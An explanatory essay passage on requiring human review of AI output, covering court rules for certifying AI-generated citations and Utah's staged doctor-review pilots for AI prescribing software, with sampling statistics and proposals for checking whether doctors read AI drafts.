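Courts have so far made the people who file documents responsible for checking AI output. In June 2026 Connecticut's judges began requiring all filers to verify any citations and evidence that came from generative AI (Law360, *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*). In November the federal appeals court in Denver adopted a rule requiring lawyers and people representing themselves to certify that a human has verified every cited authority and quotation. From the start of 2027 the court can strike out a filing, dismiss an appeal or impose a fine for breaches (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check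 rule*). A committee advising Pennsylvania's Supreme Court is also considering a verification rule (Altoona Mirror, 2026, *State may require court filers to verify AI citations*).

The certificate and the automated check would work well together. If a lawyer certifies a citation that a computer can't find, the lawyer has either made a false statement or checked very badly, and the court has a record of both the certificate and the failed search. Courts would have to decide when to run the check. Warning lawyers before they submit a filing would prevent most of the harm, but the regulator would never learn who relied on the warning. Counting the warnings for each lawyer would preserve some of that information.

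### Review as a condition of using AI

Utah has made review part of the permission to use AI. In October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York company, announced a pilot in which its software diagnoses acne from a questionnaire and a face scan and can prescribe a short list of treatments for the skin. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the stages:

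| Stage | Patients | Review by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors independently approve every prescription before it goes out |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect |

To move up a stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the software and the doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. If a severe adverse event occurs, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and go back to having doctors review everything, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

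Sampling works better here than it would for most human professionals, because one system makes all the decisions. If the software wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month in the third stage and 1% were wrong, the monthly sample of 100 would have a 63% chance of including an error, and three months of samples would have a 95% chance. Each wrong prescription would still have only a 10% chance of routine review. The safety target is less demanding than it sounds, because even if none of 500 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%, or 1 patient in 170. The true rate for acne creams is probably far lower.

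An earlier pilot shows how much the agreement figure depends on the reviewers. Doctronic's software renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. ICT Health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that doctors agreed with 91% of its renewal decisions, which would fail Nolla's 95% test, but that agreement rose to 97% after a second doctor reviewed them. The first-round reviewers worked for Doctronic, and the state has since started an independent review (Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). A third company, Legion Health, needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 renewals and 99% on the next 1,000 (TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*). If two doctors agree with each other less often than these thresholds require, the software could fail because of disagreement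 between reviewers.

The early safety record is good but short. After about three months, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents from the Doctronic pilot, and the company rated disagreements between its software and doctors as minor-to-moderate risks at most (Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board still asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused because a doctor was then reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026)). That reason will be weaker once doctors review only a sample of renewals.

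These pilots review the software rather than the doctors. Every prescription is issued under a supervising doctor's licence, but in Nolla's third stage, nine in ten would not routinely be read by a doctor. In ordinary practice, signing so much AI output unread could be misuse. In the pilots, review partly replaces discipline. Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Nolla's agreement also limits what the state's licensing division can do, but patients harmed by the software can still sue, and the company cannot disclaim liability in its terms of use (Utah Office of AI Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

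A clinic could adapt the design to test doctors. When a doctor starts using an AI scribe, a colleague could compare the first 100 signed notes with the recordings and then check a random 10% of later notes. If 5% of the signed notes contained an error and the colleague recognised 60% of those errors, the colleague would have a 95% chance of finding at least one in the first 100 notes, compared with 26% in a 10-file review. Doctors would probably take more care while they knew that somebody was reading every note, so the later random checks would better reflect their usual habits.

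Software could also test whether doctors check drafts by planting an error in an occasional draft and removing it after the doctor signs. Airport scanners test security staff similarly, by adding images of weapons to pictures of ordinary luggage. The clinic would need to be certain that no planted error reached a patient's record, but if a doctor repeatedly signed such drafts without correcting them, it would have direct evidence that the doctor wasn't reading them.
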